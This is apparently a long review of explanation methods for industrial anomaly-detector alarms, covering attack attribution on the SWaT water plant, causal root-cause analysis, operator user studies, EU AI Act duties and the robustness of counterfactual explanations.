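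The type of manipulation also mattered. Even with the ideal window, LEMNA placed manipulated sensors at about 0.08 on average, but on/off actuators such as valves at 0.25 to 0.29. Small manipulations were harder to trace than large ones, and gradual ones were harder still in five simulated cases that all three networks detected. When the false value rose slowly, LEMNA's average position with the convolutional network worsened from 0.12 to 0.55, which is no better than guessing. A slowly drifting sensor would look much the same.

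### What carries over to counterfactuals

The percentages don't carry over to counterfactual explanations. Fung and colleagues did include two simple counterfactual scores, computed by swapping one signal between the actual input and its normal average and measuring how the error changes. They left these scores out of the comparison on attacks because they were not among the best methods in the preliminary test. They did not search for a set of changes that would have silenced the alarm.

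The timing problem probably carries over. Once the rest of the plant has responded, a counterfactual has to undo the responses as well as the original manipulation, and a search for the smallest change does not favor the original manipulation over the responses. Early alarms may be less of a problem for methods that change only a short suspect stretch, because these methods can leave the normal readings before it unchanged.

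These results are consistent with the 97% success rate for faulty pressure sensors in a simulated water network, where a broken sensor didn't alter the flow of water. In SWaT, controllers act on the readings, so a false reading soon changes how the plant runs. A method that does well on sensors that only measure may therefore do much worse on sensors whose readings controllers use.

Later work hasn't solved the problem. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* lists results for 24 SWaT attacks. For ten of them, none of the manipulated signals were among the method's top three. The method did find AIT504. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) attributes the problem to the way LIME, SHAP and LEMNA focus on individual signals. It proposes factorization machines, which also learn weights for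 pairs of signals, so a pump command can count as suspicious because of a particular sensor's reading.

### Modelling what drives what

Root-cause methods start from a model of how the variables affect each other. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) uses a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. If the graph has no loops, the probability of a set of readings splits into one factor for each variable:

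$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_j P(x_j\mid \mathrm{pa}_j)$$

Here pa_j stands for the direct causes of variable j. Each factor describes one mechanism in the plant. The method assumes that most mechanisms worked as usual during the anomaly and looks for the few that did not.

Suppose a pump circulates coolant through a machine. Normally the flow in litres per minute is the pump speed divided by 20, and the temperature in degrees is 90 minus the flow. An alarm sounds above 60 degrees.

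| Variable | Normal value | Value today | Expected today from its direct cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| pump speed | 1,000 rpm | 1,000 rpm | (no cause in the model) |
| flow | 50 l/min | 20 l/min | 50 l/min |
| temperature | 40 °C | 70 °C | 70 °C |

The counterfactual explanation is that the alarm would not have gone off if the temperature had been 60 degrees. The causal model shows that the temperature is normal for so little coolant and that the fault lies between the pump and the flow, possibly in a blocked filter.

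A model of this kind can also predict what an action would do. If the blockage reduces the flow to the speed divided by 50, running the pump at 1,500 rpm would give 30 litres per minute and bring the temperature down to 60 degrees. But the figure of 50 applies only to the blocked machine, so it can't be estimated from data on normal operation. An engineer would have to measure how the flow responds, or know how blocked filters behave.

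The main difficulty is getting the causal graph right. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) points out that expert knowledge can be incomplete and that graphs learned from data can be wrong, because there are too few data or the data break the method's assumptions. It proposes statistical tests based on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. If a graph repeatedly shows mildly unusual values causing extreme ones, it is probably wrong. A graph that passes the tests may still be wrong, but an engineer could use them to discard some bad graphs.

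The tests limit false rejections when the graph has no loops, but control systems have many. A tank's level determines the valve position, which determines the inflow, which changes the level. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda, 2025) presents a method that allows loops and doesn't require a known graph. It returns a shortlist containing the true root causes, along with any direct causes that lie on a loop with them. If the tank's level is the root cause, the inflow also stays on the list, and someone has to inspect both.

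Schkoda's guarantee requires linear relationships and a strong disturbance that spreads by the same equations as in normal operation. On/off valves are not linear. If an attacker replaces a reading with a fixed value, the reading also no longer depends on the real level, which seems to break the condition that the equations stay the same.

In an industrial plant, engineers already know much of the causal graph from the piping diagrams and control logic. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) relies on this knowledge to trace an overflow attack in SWaT. Its attribution accounts for dependencies between signals but doesn't show the direction of cause and effect, so someone who knows how the controllers work has to supply it.

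Other researchers use causal models for detection as well. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.923 in one comparison, against 0.900 for the best of six other methods. The margins of error overlap, so diagnosis is a stronger reason to build such a model than better detection. Slow sensor manipulation was again the hardest type of attack to detect, with 83% caught.

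### The causes of a prediction

A method called "causal" in a paper's title may not find causes in the plant. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) explains what causes a piece of software to make a particular prediction. The software reads a log of events and predicts how a case will turn out, for example whether a loan applicant will accept an offer.

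They argue that ordinary counterfactuals mishandle several situations. In one, a blood transfusion causes both an allergic reaction and a high potassium level. The patient dies of the reaction but would otherwise have died of the high potassium, so a simple counterfactual test wrongly rules out the reaction as the cause. Philosophers call this preemption. An industrial example is a pump that shuts down because of overheating shortly before low oil would have stopped it.

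Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causality handles such cases by holding some facts fixed. The low-oil shutdown did not happen. If one holds that fact fixed and removes the overheating, the pump keeps running, so the overheating counts as the cause. The theory also assigns each variable a responsibility, which is 1 divided by the smallest number of variables, including itself, that one has to change or hold fixed to show that it mattered. If two sensor faults could each have set off an alarm alone, each has a responsibility of ½.

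Yaacov and colleagues have no causal model of the processes they study, so they train a neural network on past logs to act as a simulator. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Generate 100 sequences similar to the real one and add them to the recorded ones.
2. Pick out those that lead to a different prediction.
3. For each of these, find the earliest point after which every matching sequence gets the new prediction, and list the events that had changed by then.
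4. Discard a list if part of it was enough to change the prediction in another sequence.
5. Give the events on shorter lists more responsibility.

The method uses only sequences that are possible under the simulator, which avoids absurd changes such as cancelling a cardiac arrest while leaving the organ failure that caused it. But it never holds other events fixed, the step that resolves preemption, because doing so could produce sequences that can't occur. If a log recorded both the overheating and the low oil, the method would have to change both to keep the pump running, and would assign them equal responsibility.

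The tests used 22 data sets from nine logs, mostly of business and hospital processes. With a neural network as the monitor, the explanations were shorter than LIME's on 21 data sets. SHAP ran out of memory on 12 data sets, and the new method gave shorter explanations on six of the other ten. The average time per explanation ranged from 0.03 seconds to almost ten minutes. None of the tests checked whether the events in an explanation had caused the real outcome, because the logs don't contain that information. The method could be adapted to alarm logs, but it would need a simulator of the plant, and one trained only on normal logs would simulate faults poorly.

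### When the wording and the score come apart

Some recent systems for surveillance video explain their alarms in sentences, but these explanations may fail to describe even the detector. In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) put counterfactual questions to Holmes-VAU, which combines a language model with an anomaly score for each part of a video. They asked which anomalies would occur without a particular element of the scene, and compared the answer and the scores with those for the standard question.

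| Video | Element to leave out | What happened to the explanation | Anomaly scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| robbery | a person | still mentioned that person | nearly identical |
| earthquake | the earthquake | changed from a car accident to a normal street | below 0.2 both times |
| strong wind | the wind | still described a tornado | nearly identical |

The scores barely moved whether or not the wording changed. In the earthquake video, the standard explanation reported an accident although the scores were low. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev say such systems usually produce the text and the score in separate branches, so the text is a description added afterwards.

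The steady scores show that an operator can't find out what the score depends on by asking the language model. They don't prove that the person or the wind was irrelevant to the detector, because there were only three videos and the question changed the instructions but not the pictures.

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev changed the input itself for seven other detectors. A language model first listed the people or objects in each training video, their actions and the outcomes. A second model learned to predict such a list from the numerical features that the detectors receive, and a third regenerated the features with parts of the list removed. On one collection of crime videos, removing the chains of events that led to an outcome lowered the AUC of six detectors by 4.2 to 6.8 points. AUC measures how well a detector's scores rank abnormal frames above normal ones. Removing the same number of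 items at random changed the AUC by less than 1.5 points.

The random removals are an important control because an explanation tool can create the effect it is supposed to measure. When D'Amicantonio and Bondarev trained the regenerating model to make its altered versions differ from the original, random removals also caused large drops, up to 42 points for one detector. Tests of counterfactuals for sensor data would benefit from a similar control, such as changing the readings of randomly chosen sensors by the same total amount as the counterfactual does.

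Even the better version of this audit doesn't find the cause of an event. It describes a detector's behaviour over a collection of videos, and the chains of events come from the language model. When three language models described the same videos, their descriptions largely agreed on what was in them but agreed little on which action led to which outcome.

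## Do these explanations help operators?

An explanation can describe the detector correctly, and even name the right sensor, without helping the reader make a better decision. Testing whether it helps requires an experiment with people. Only one such experiment seems to have tested counterfactual explanations of a time-series detector's alarms, and its participants were not operators.

### The taxi experiment

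In *Towards Meaningful Anomaly Detection*, Schemmer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) wanted a task that people without technical training could learn quickly. They used New York taxi records because they considered the usual industrial data sets too complex. From the taxi records they computed six hourly figures, including the number of trips, tips as a share of the fare and the number of passengers per trip. They trained an autoencoder on data from 2016 and took the anomalies from 2018 data.

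Storms and holidays both disturb taxi traffic, so the detector flags both. During a storm, trips are fewer and shorter, and tips make up more of the fare. Holidays usually have more trips during the night and more passengers per taxi later on. Participants had to say whether each of eight anomalies was caused by extreme weather. Four were, three were caused by holidays, and one was caused by neither. An engineer has a similar task when separating machine faults from planned shutdowns.

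Both groups saw a plot of the previous three weeks and a close-up of the anomaly, with the time of day but not the date. For one group, the close-up also showed counterfactual curves. Schemmer and colleagues made these with CoMTE, the method that swaps in recorded normal traces. On average, the curves changed 3.2 of the six figures. The instructions called the curves "expected values" and did not mention AI or counterfactuals.

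| | Without counterfactuals | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 22 | 21 |
| Correct answers | 55.11% | 70.24% |
| Average time per anomaly | 30.9 s | 25.9 s |
| Rated mental load from the presentation | 3.21 | 3.82 |

The group with counterfactuals averaged about 5.6 correct answers out of eight, compared with 4.4 for the other group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). Based on the test statistic, a random member of the group with counterfactuals would score higher than a random member of the other group about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. The differences in time and mental load were not significant, and the load was, if anything, higher with counterfactuals. Accuracy was higher with counterfactuals for both storms and other events, but neither difference was significant by itself.

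Schemmer and colleagues recruited 66 participants and analysed 43, although the paper's introduction gives the number as 64. They excluded four people who rushed through the tasks, 17 who failed questions about the task and the plots, and two statistical outliers. Both outliers were in the group with counterfactuals, and they don't say on which measure these two stood out. If each had got only two answers right, including them would lower that group's accuracy to about 66%, which would reduce its advantage but not eliminate it.

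### What it supports for trained operators

Without the counterfactuals, participants did little better than chance. An operator with years of experience at the same plant starts from a much higher level and so has less room to improve. Schemmer and colleagues conclude the opposite, that because lay people benefited, experts may benefit even more. Either could be true. An expert has less need for a curve showing normal behavior, but may face hundreds of signals rather than six, which makes a short selection more valuable.

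The experiment also can't show that the benefit came from counterfactuals in particular. The comparison group saw neither an expected curve nor a selection of the relevant figures, and a plain forecast or a ranked list of signals might have helped just as much. The group with counterfactuals also received an extra introduction on how to read them.

Knowledge of the subject mattered too. In a pilot session, five people with backgrounds in machine learning said the gap between the two curves was not enough to classify an event. Schemmer and colleagues therefore first taught all participants the typical patterns of storms and holidays. For people who already know what different events look like, the result supports showing what the detector would have accepted as normal. It does not show that counterfactuals help an operator find a fault, since nobody in the experiment had to find one.

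### What plant operators asked for

In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues showed a dashboard to five operators from the coal-fired plant at Boxberg, Germany, and interviewed them in September 2023. The operators' experience ranged from a few months to 40 years, and each interview lasted about 15 minutes.

The dashboard showed how much each signal had contributed to an anomaly, and all five operators gave this their highest rating because they could see from it where to send a colleague. This is a feature attribution, not a counterfactual. The plot of actual against normal readings was rated almost as highly, and most operators found it "absolutely helpful". To make the same comparison in their present system, they have to look up a sensor's limits and its readings in separate places. The normal curve was the autoencoder's reconstruction, which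 is not always a valid counterfactual.

Dix and colleagues doubted that a list of related alarms would add anything, since the control system already displays every alarm. The operators liked the list because it saved them from searching. They also wanted to decide for themselves what to do, and one field operator pointed out that a strange engine noise can be heard only next to the engine. The operators were commenting on a demonstration that used exported data, and they gave their opinions to the people who had built it. The study did not measure whether anyone found a fault faster.

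Other interviews also show that operators need help understanding alarms, but not that counterfactual or contrastive explanations would provide it. For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners and found that they often struggle with diagnosing alarms rather than detecting anomalies. Limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology were among the obstacles to using AI. To build trust, the paper recommends pilot projects in which practitioners can try out a model and see how it works.

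### Preferences depend on the situation

Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang's study of smart homes and offices compared counterfactual with ordinary causal explanations. Seventeen people, recruited through personal contacts, ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation for each of six puzzling scenes. They showed no clear overall preference between the two types, but preferred causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change something.

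In a questionnaire afterwards, participants rated the language of the causal explanations much higher than that of the counterfactual ones (4.24 against 2.94), but rated the content almost equally (3.53 against 3.65). The wording partly explains the gap in language ratings. One causal explanation was that a door was locked because it was before 8:30 a.m. The counterfactual version was that the door would be open "if it was not before 8:30 a.m.", which takes longer to work out and adds no information.

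Trapp and colleagues found that people favoured causal explanations most in the earliest scenes, which involved urgent or simple events. It is uncertain whether time pressure caused this, because participants may have needed a few scenes to get used to counterfactual sentences. The preference for counterfactuals when people want to fix something may not apply to alarms, since someone in a smart home can often do what the explanation describes and an operator usually can't.

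The same caution applies to the human ratings in *GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025). The system recognises hand gestures by radar, and the counterfactual shows someone who swiped diagonally how to move so that the system recognises a horizontal swipe. Five evaluators marked an explanation as interpretable if it clearly corrected the gesture and showed how to adjust the movement. The paper doesn't report whether the evaluators knew which method had produced each explanation.

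| Method | Plausible according to an automatic test | Interpretable according to people |
|---|---|---|
| GenFacts | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| Multi-SpaCE | 71.9% | 5.5% |
| CoMTE | 68.8% | 38.6% |

In the middle row, Multi-SpaCE did slightly better than CoMTE on the automatic plausibility test, yet people found its explanations far less interpretable. The two columns don't cover exactly the same gestures, since the evaluators saw only ambiguous diagonal ones. Even so, the gap is a reason not to substitute computed plausibility for human ratings, and this applies to alarms as well as to the gestures rated here.

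### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre on six cases from their own workplace, drawn from more than 30,000 logged events. The analysts had their usual tools but no generated explanations. They decided whether each case was a true or false alarm and gave the reason in their own words.

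Analysts made the correct decision in 83% of answers, but only 39% of their reasons matched the actual cause. In one case, a scheduled scan for security weaknesses set off 15 alerts that looked suspicious on their own, but an analyst could easily clear the case by looking up the scanning server's role in the centre's database. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted how accurate an analyst's reasons were. In some cases, the analysts complained of missing information that their tools could have given them.

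This suggests a gap in the taxi experiment, which scored only the decision. An operator who dismisses an alarm as a sensor fault may be right by luck, then make the same guess when a pipe is leaking. A test of explanations for alarms should also ask people what caused the alarm and compare their answers with the known cause. Nobody seems to have done this yet with operators who are given counterfactual explanations.

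### What to put on the screen

The studies still suggest that a display should plot the observed and expected curves on the same axes, so that the operator doesn't have to look up the normal values elsewhere. In the example with three pressure sensors, the display would show the 44 m observed at A against the 50 m predicted from B and C. It should also draw the detector's limit as a separate line at 48 m, so that no one mistakes it for the healthy pressure.

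The limit line also shows the detector's margin, which is 4 m here. One of the Boxberg operators asked for a threshold line on the plot of anomaly scores, preferably one each user could adjust. Security analysts in *Survey Perspective* (2025) similarly wanted a confidence score with each alert, along with the contribution of each input. The margin does not measure danger, since a dead sensor that reads zero has an enormous margin but may need only a new cable.

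An explanation should show only a few sensors. Schemmer and colleagues cite earlier research that people can process only about four variables at once. But showing only the sensors changed by the counterfactual can leave out too much. For the truck signal that went flat, *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* also plotted the healthy partner signal, without which a reader can't see that the flat line is wrong.

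Plotting the readings around an alarm gives the operator something to compare it with. A pressure drop from 50 to 44 m within a minute suggests a different event from the same drop over a fortnight, even though the last reading and its counterfactual are identical. A week or more of readings also shows whether the pressure always drops on Monday mornings. The plot should mark when the sensor was last repaired or recalibrated, if the system has that information.

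### One alarm, two messages

The following message contains a valid counterfactual for the example and would still be a bad one:

> ANOMALY DETECTED. Score 6.0. Recommended correction: PT-4471-A +4.0. Predicted status after correction: NORMAL.

"Recommended correction" sounds like an instruction to raise the pressure, although the change applies only to the reading. The score has no unit or limit. Experienced staff understand the sensor's code, but the Boxberg operators said that a young field operator can't be expected to understand such codes at first glance, and asked for plain names. "NORMAL" means only that the detector would raise no alarm at 48 m, but it suggests that the network would be healthy.

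A better version would be:

> Sensor A on Mill Street triggered a pressure alarm at 02:40. It reads 44 m, but the expected value based on sensors B and C is about 50 m. With B and C unchanged, a reading of 48 m at A would not have triggered the alarm. A leak near A or a faulty sensor could cause this. Checking A with a portable gauge before sending a digging crew could show which.

The better message starts with the place and the causal explanation, because people find causal wording easier and may not read any further. The counterfactual comes third and describes what would have happened to the alarm, not what to do to the pressure. Naming both possible events keeps the operator from settling on one too early, and the last sentence suggests the measurement that distinguishes them. An engineer has to write this recommendation, because it relies on knowledge about water networks and doesn't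 follow from the counterfactual. The better message is more than twice as long, which matters when many messages arrive together.

### When a helpful explanation misleads

People can find an explanation helpful and still misjudge the detector's prediction. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measured this in 582 responses from 32 participants. Participants saw a product image, the detector's prediction and an explanation, then said whether the prediction seemed correct and whether the explanation helped. The study counts an explanation as misleading if the participant found it helpful but misjudged the prediction.

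The paper's own method computes its prediction from scores for understandable concepts, and 3.1% of its explanations were misleading. The figures for two systems built on language models were 11.7% and 18.4%. The system that misled people most also seemed marginally the most helpful, so a satisfaction survey would have favoured it. Because every response concerned a picture with an explanation, the study can't show how many of the misled people would have made the same mistake without one.

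Counterfactual explanations for sensor alarms carry a similar risk, because the plot for a false alarm can look just as convincing as the plot for a real one. The taxi experiment could not measure this over-reliance, because every anomaly was a real event and the task was to classify it. To measure it, an experiment would have to include false alarms and explanations that wrongly point to a healthy sensor, then count how often people follow them.

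Past diagnoses can mislead in the same way. The Boxberg dashboard highlights similar earlier anomalies, so an operator may learn that the last one came from a clogged coal mill. This saves time if the mill is clogged again but wastes it otherwise. The dashboard also let users reject anomalies, and the operators feared the opposite error, that "chronic dissenters" would reject every one, which could train the detector to stop flagging real faults.

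### During a flood of alarms

Operators have the least attention to spare for explanations when alarms are most frequent. At Boxberg, almost nothing happens on a good shift, but the workload rises sharply when something goes wrong. Participants in the taxi experiment needed about 26 seconds per anomaly with the counterfactuals. If one failed pump set off a hundred alarms, reading an explanation of each at that pace would take 43 minutes. Operators are faster than first-time participants, but they would not read a hundred plots during an emergency.

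It would be better to group alarms that started together and share sensors, and to explain each group once. The first line of the explanation should give the place and the reading, and the curves should open with a click. The Boxberg operators similarly suggested a separate screen or a display that opens on demand, because their existing screens are already quite full. The counterfactual can often wait until the plant is safe and an engineer has time to ask why the detector reacted as it did.

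### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in certain other critical infrastructure. Its recitals give water pressure monitoring as an example and exclude components that serve only cybersecurity. The provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that help users interpret its output, and the people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, and override it. These duties do not require counterfactual explanations. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them, but the text adopted in 2024 excludes critical infrastructure. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27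 July 2026 moved their starting date for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the duties on instructions and oversight.

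## How stable are the explanations, and how can they be tested?

An explanation can mislead even when a solver finds exactly the smallest change that would have prevented the alarm. A slightly different reading, the next alarm from the same leak, or a retrained detector may produce a different explanation. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) lists 35 methods meant to prevent this. Eighteen of them guard against changes to the model, and only five against small changes to the input. This emphasis suits loan decisions, where an applicant may need months to raise their income and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. In a monitoring system, noise is the more pressing problem because it affects every reading.

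### Two answers, and 10 cm of noise

Suppose a leak between sensors A and C has left the three pressures at 46, 50 and 48 m. The residuals are 3 m at A, 3 m at B and zero at C, so the alarm sounds. If the explanation may change only one sensor, it can either raise A by 2 m or lower B by 2 m, and these answers are equally short. Both are valid, but A is near the leak, while B is a sensor that the leak hasn't affected. The choice may depend only on the order in which the program lists the sensors.

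The Rashomon effect occurs when several models fit the same data about equally well. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) connects this effect with explanations that fail after a model changes. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, and it also suits cases where several explanations are equally good.

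Noise can break the tie either way:

| A's reading (B at 50 m, C at 48 m) | Raise A by | Lower B by | Shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45.9 m | 2.1 m | 2.2 m | raise A |
| 46.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | tie |
| 46.1 m | 1.9 m | 1.8 m | lower B |

A shift of 10 cm is less than the 15 cm of sensor noise that Mu and colleagues assumed in their leak study. Other detectors can be even more sensitive. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) cites earlier work in which gradient searches gave radically different explanations for very similar inputs. According to *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), someone can train a model to behave this way on purpose.

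The remedy in the 2023 paper is to report several diverse counterfactuals. In the example, the pair "A or B" is the same in all three rows, although the shorter answer changes. But the operator then has two sensors to check and no indication of which is faulty. Dropping the one-sensor limit also helps. The smallest total change would then raise A and lower B by 67 cm each, and the noise in the table would alter those amounts by at most 10 cm. However, the healthy sensor would appear in every explanation.

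According to *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023), whether explanations should remain consistent after slight changes or reflect them depends on the application. In a monitoring system, the explanation for an alarm should stay the same when only noise changes the readings, but it should change if a second leak occurs.

### One event, many explanations

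A leak or a broken sensor usually sets off a series of alarms, and most methods explain each one separately. The autoencoder method in *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* runs a new search for each window of 64 time steps, even though two windows that start one step apart share 63 of them. The method changes a signal only if that signal's error stays high for more than 90% of the window, or at least 58 steps, so a single reading can add a signal to the explanation or remove it.

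One way to combine the explanations of successive alarms, as Artelt and colleagues suggested, is to compute a single explanation for all of them:

$$\min_{x'}\ \sum_k \max_t\,|x'_{t,k}-x_{t,k}|\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x'_t)\le\tau\quad\text{for every alarm } t$$

Here x_{t,k} is sensor k's reading at alarm t. The search minimizes the sum of each sensor's largest change across the alarms. Once it has raised A by 2 m for one alarm, raising A by up to 2 m for the others adds nothing to the sum, whereas changing B as well would increase it. If the virtual sensors are linear, this is still a linear program. If the three rows of the table were successive alarms and only one sensor could change, the search would raise A, because the largest change needed is 2.1 m for A and 2.2 m for B.

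This makes the explanation consistent but not necessarily correct, because the choice between the two sensors still depends on 10 cm. Because the formula counts only the largest change, one very noisy reading can determine the result. The software also has to wait for several alarms and work out which belong together. If two leaks overlap, it may give them a single explanation.

### A margin below the threshold

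Noise can also invalidate the counterfactual itself. In the original example, with A at 44 m and the others at 50 m, the closest counterfactual puts A at 48 m, where its residual is exactly the permitted 2 m. If B had read 10 cm higher, the alarm would still have sounded with A at 48 m.

A margin prevents this. If every reading may be off by up to e metres, a residual can grow by at most

$$e\,\Bigl(1+\sum_k|w_k|\Bigr)$$

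where the w_k are the virtual sensor's weights. The two weights are ½, so the limit is 2e. For errors of up to 15 cm, the search has to bring every residual down to 1.7 m, which puts A at 48.3 m. The alarm would then have stayed silent for every combination of errors of that size. The change is 30 cm larger, and 48.3 m no longer shows where the alarm starts, so a display would need both figures.

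Jiang and colleagues report that a higher score for the desired class doesn't ensure robustness in complex nonlinear models such as neural networks, because the score can fall steeply nearby. Some methods therefore require high scores for neighbouring inputs as well. Haldar, John and Saha (2021) applied this idea to anomaly detectors in *Reliable Counterfactual Explanations for Autoencoder based Anomalies*. They count a counterfactual as robust if no input within a certain distance of it is classified as anomalous, and add this as a constraint on the search.

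For a linear detector, the formula above is enough to meet such a requirement. With a neural network, an engineer has to either test a sample of nearby inputs, which can miss one that fails, or use a slower method that proves no nearby input fails. Choosing a counterfactual that resembles many normal records may also help, since *Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (2023) cites experiments in which counterfactuals in dense regions of the data were more robust.

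### After retraining

The most systematic evidence on retraining comes from Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*. They tested eight methods on small neural networks trained on data about tumours, diabetes, wine and credit. They computed each counterfactual once, then checked it on 200 changed versions of the network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. For the tumour data, the shares of counterfactuals that remained valid included:

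| Method | Small random changes to the network's parameters | Same training data, new random starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 96% | 50% |
| APΔS | 94% | 11% |
| RobX | at least 99.4% | at least 99.4% |

APΔS comes with a probabilistic guarantee, but only against small changes to the parameters. On average, such changes altered 0.95% of the network's predictions, while retraining from a new starting point altered 4.57%. The guarantee was correct but offered little protection against ordinary retraining.

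RobX checks whether the model's answer stays steady when noise is added to a candidate counterfactual. If it doesn't, RobX moves the candidate towards a recorded example where the answer is steady. The stricter of its two settings always gave the most robust counterfactuals, but also the most distant ones. On the credit data, it increased the average distance from 0.96 to 1.37 without making the counterfactuals noticeably more robust. BetaRCE tests its candidates on 32 retrained models during the search, which requires training those models first. For every data set and kind of change, at least 91% of its counterfactuals remained valid.

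These percentages come from classifiers of tabular data and may be quite different for detectors of sensor faults. Retraining also does less harm to an alarm explanation than to advice for a loan applicant, because the explanation remains true of the detector that raised the alarm. Retraining causes problems when an engineer compares this week's explanations with last month's, or when a diagnostic classifier has learned from the old detector's fingerprints. Storing the detector's version with each explanation and rechecking the stored counterfactuals after retraining would show which ones no longer hold. For alarms, this seems a better remedy than making every counterfactual less close to the original input.

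### When the detector is out of date

A detector can become outdated when the plant changes for a good reason. Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, using data from a simulated steel mill that rolls strips to different thicknesses. They trained four standard detectors, including an isolation forest, the local outlier factor and an autoencoder, on data from the mill's main product. The detectors tended to flag three rarer products as abnormal, just as they flagged a failing bearing.

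A counterfactual for such a false alarm would be valid but misleading, because it would describe how the mill ran with the old product. For example, the counterfactual might be that the alarm would have stayed silent if a motor had drawn less current, even though the new product needs that current. Retraining the detector automatically whenever the data change is a risky remedy because the detector may learn to accept a failure as normal.

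Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues leave it to an expert to decide whether something is broken. Their method first looks for a lasting change in the data. In the test, it found all four changes, 10 to 50 samples late. It then adapts an anomaly classifier to the new data in batches and uses SHAP to compare how much each signal contributes before and after the adaptation. The typical contributions of current and torque at the affected rolling stand shifted clearly for the bearing failure, but not for the new products. The expert considers this comparison together with the raw signals and the repair history.

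The explanations here are feature attributions rather than counterfactuals. The test contained only one simulated failure, and adapting the classifier requires some labelled samples of the new product. When Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues tried to detect the shifts in the SHAP values automatically, the program also flagged torque at two healthy stands. If the monitoring system can read the production schedule, checking whether the product has just changed would be a simpler first step.

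### Changes that exploit a quirk of the detector

A search that looks only for a small change that alters the decision may find an input that the detector gets wrong. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which popular methods could produce counterfactuals indistinguishable from adversarial examples. The retraining results fit this, because half of the simple search's counterfactuals for the tumour data stopped working when the network was retrained on the same data from a different starting point. Those counterfactuals probably depended on details of one particular network.

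*Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* shows the problem in curves. It compares its own method with two earlier ones, Glacier and M-CELS. The new method penalises a curve's distance from the ten nearest real examples of the desired class. One data set contains artificial curves in the shape of a cylinder, a bell or a funnel:

| Method | Valid | Total change | Distance from real examples of the desired class |
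|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 100% | 9.87 | 0.19 |
| Glacier | 36% | 4.06 | 1.42 |
| M-CELS | 23% | 1.50 | 2.40 |

Smaller changes produced less realistic curves. In the plots, the two earlier methods left the original shape largely intact and added alterations that the paper likens to adversarial attacks. These methods also often failed to change the decision. Glacier produced no valid counterfactuals on two of the six data sets it could handle, and the share of valid counterfactuals from M-CELS ranged from 17% on earthquake data to 100% on measurements of coffee.

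The new method scores better on realism partly because its search minimises the same kind of distance that the test measures. M-CELS did better on the earthquake data, with a distance of 0.29 compared with 0.78, although the paper reports that the new method scored best on every data set. A second measure of realism, the share of counterfactuals that an isolation forest accepts as ordinary, can be high even when the counterfactuals are invalid. Glacier scored 100% on a data set where none of its counterfactuals were valid, probably because it had hardly changed the curves.

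More realistic counterfactuals require larger changes and take longer to find, because the time for each comparison grows with the square of the series' length. The method can also copy the wrong pattern if normal operation takes several forms, as in a plant with day and night schedules. All these tests used classifiers rather than anomaly detectors.

An engineer can check an alarm's counterfactual by running it through a second, separately trained detector. If the second detector still raises an alarm, the change may have exploited a quirk of the first. The autoencoder study instead plotted real and altered windows from the truck on a two-dimensional map. Most of the counterfactuals were among the normal windows, and the 12 invalid ones were among the faulty windows.

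### What the axioms rule out

Some desirable properties can't hold together, however good the search is. Amgoud and Cooper define nine such properties for classifiers whose inputs take finitely many values, which includes pressures rounded to the nearest centimetre. They prove that seven combinations are impossible, and that some method can satisfy any combination their results don't exclude. Besides the conflict over strong validity described earlier, two of the impossible combinations matter for alarms:

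| Properties wanted together | Why they conflict in the three-sensor example |
|---|---|
| always return a non-empty explanation; give every alarm the same one; use only values that differ from the actual readings | "A at 48 m" isn't a new value for an alarm during which A already reads 48 m |
| always return an explanation; name only actual readings; guarantee silence whatever replaces them | "if A had not read 44 m" fails because the alarm would also have sounded at 43 m |

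The second row concerns what Amgoud and Cooper call necessary reasons, which identify the input values that would have to change but not what they should change to. They consider these reasons better suited to people because they are short. But necessary reasons don't always exist. The alarm at 44 m has none, because extreme enough values always set it off. Necessary reasons work better for a yes/no input such as a maintenance switch, which has only one other position.

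Amgoud and Cooper also prove that every method that minimises a distance belongs to the least demanding of their five types, which guarantees only weak validity. Engineers therefore can't get a stronger guarantee by choosing a different distance measure.

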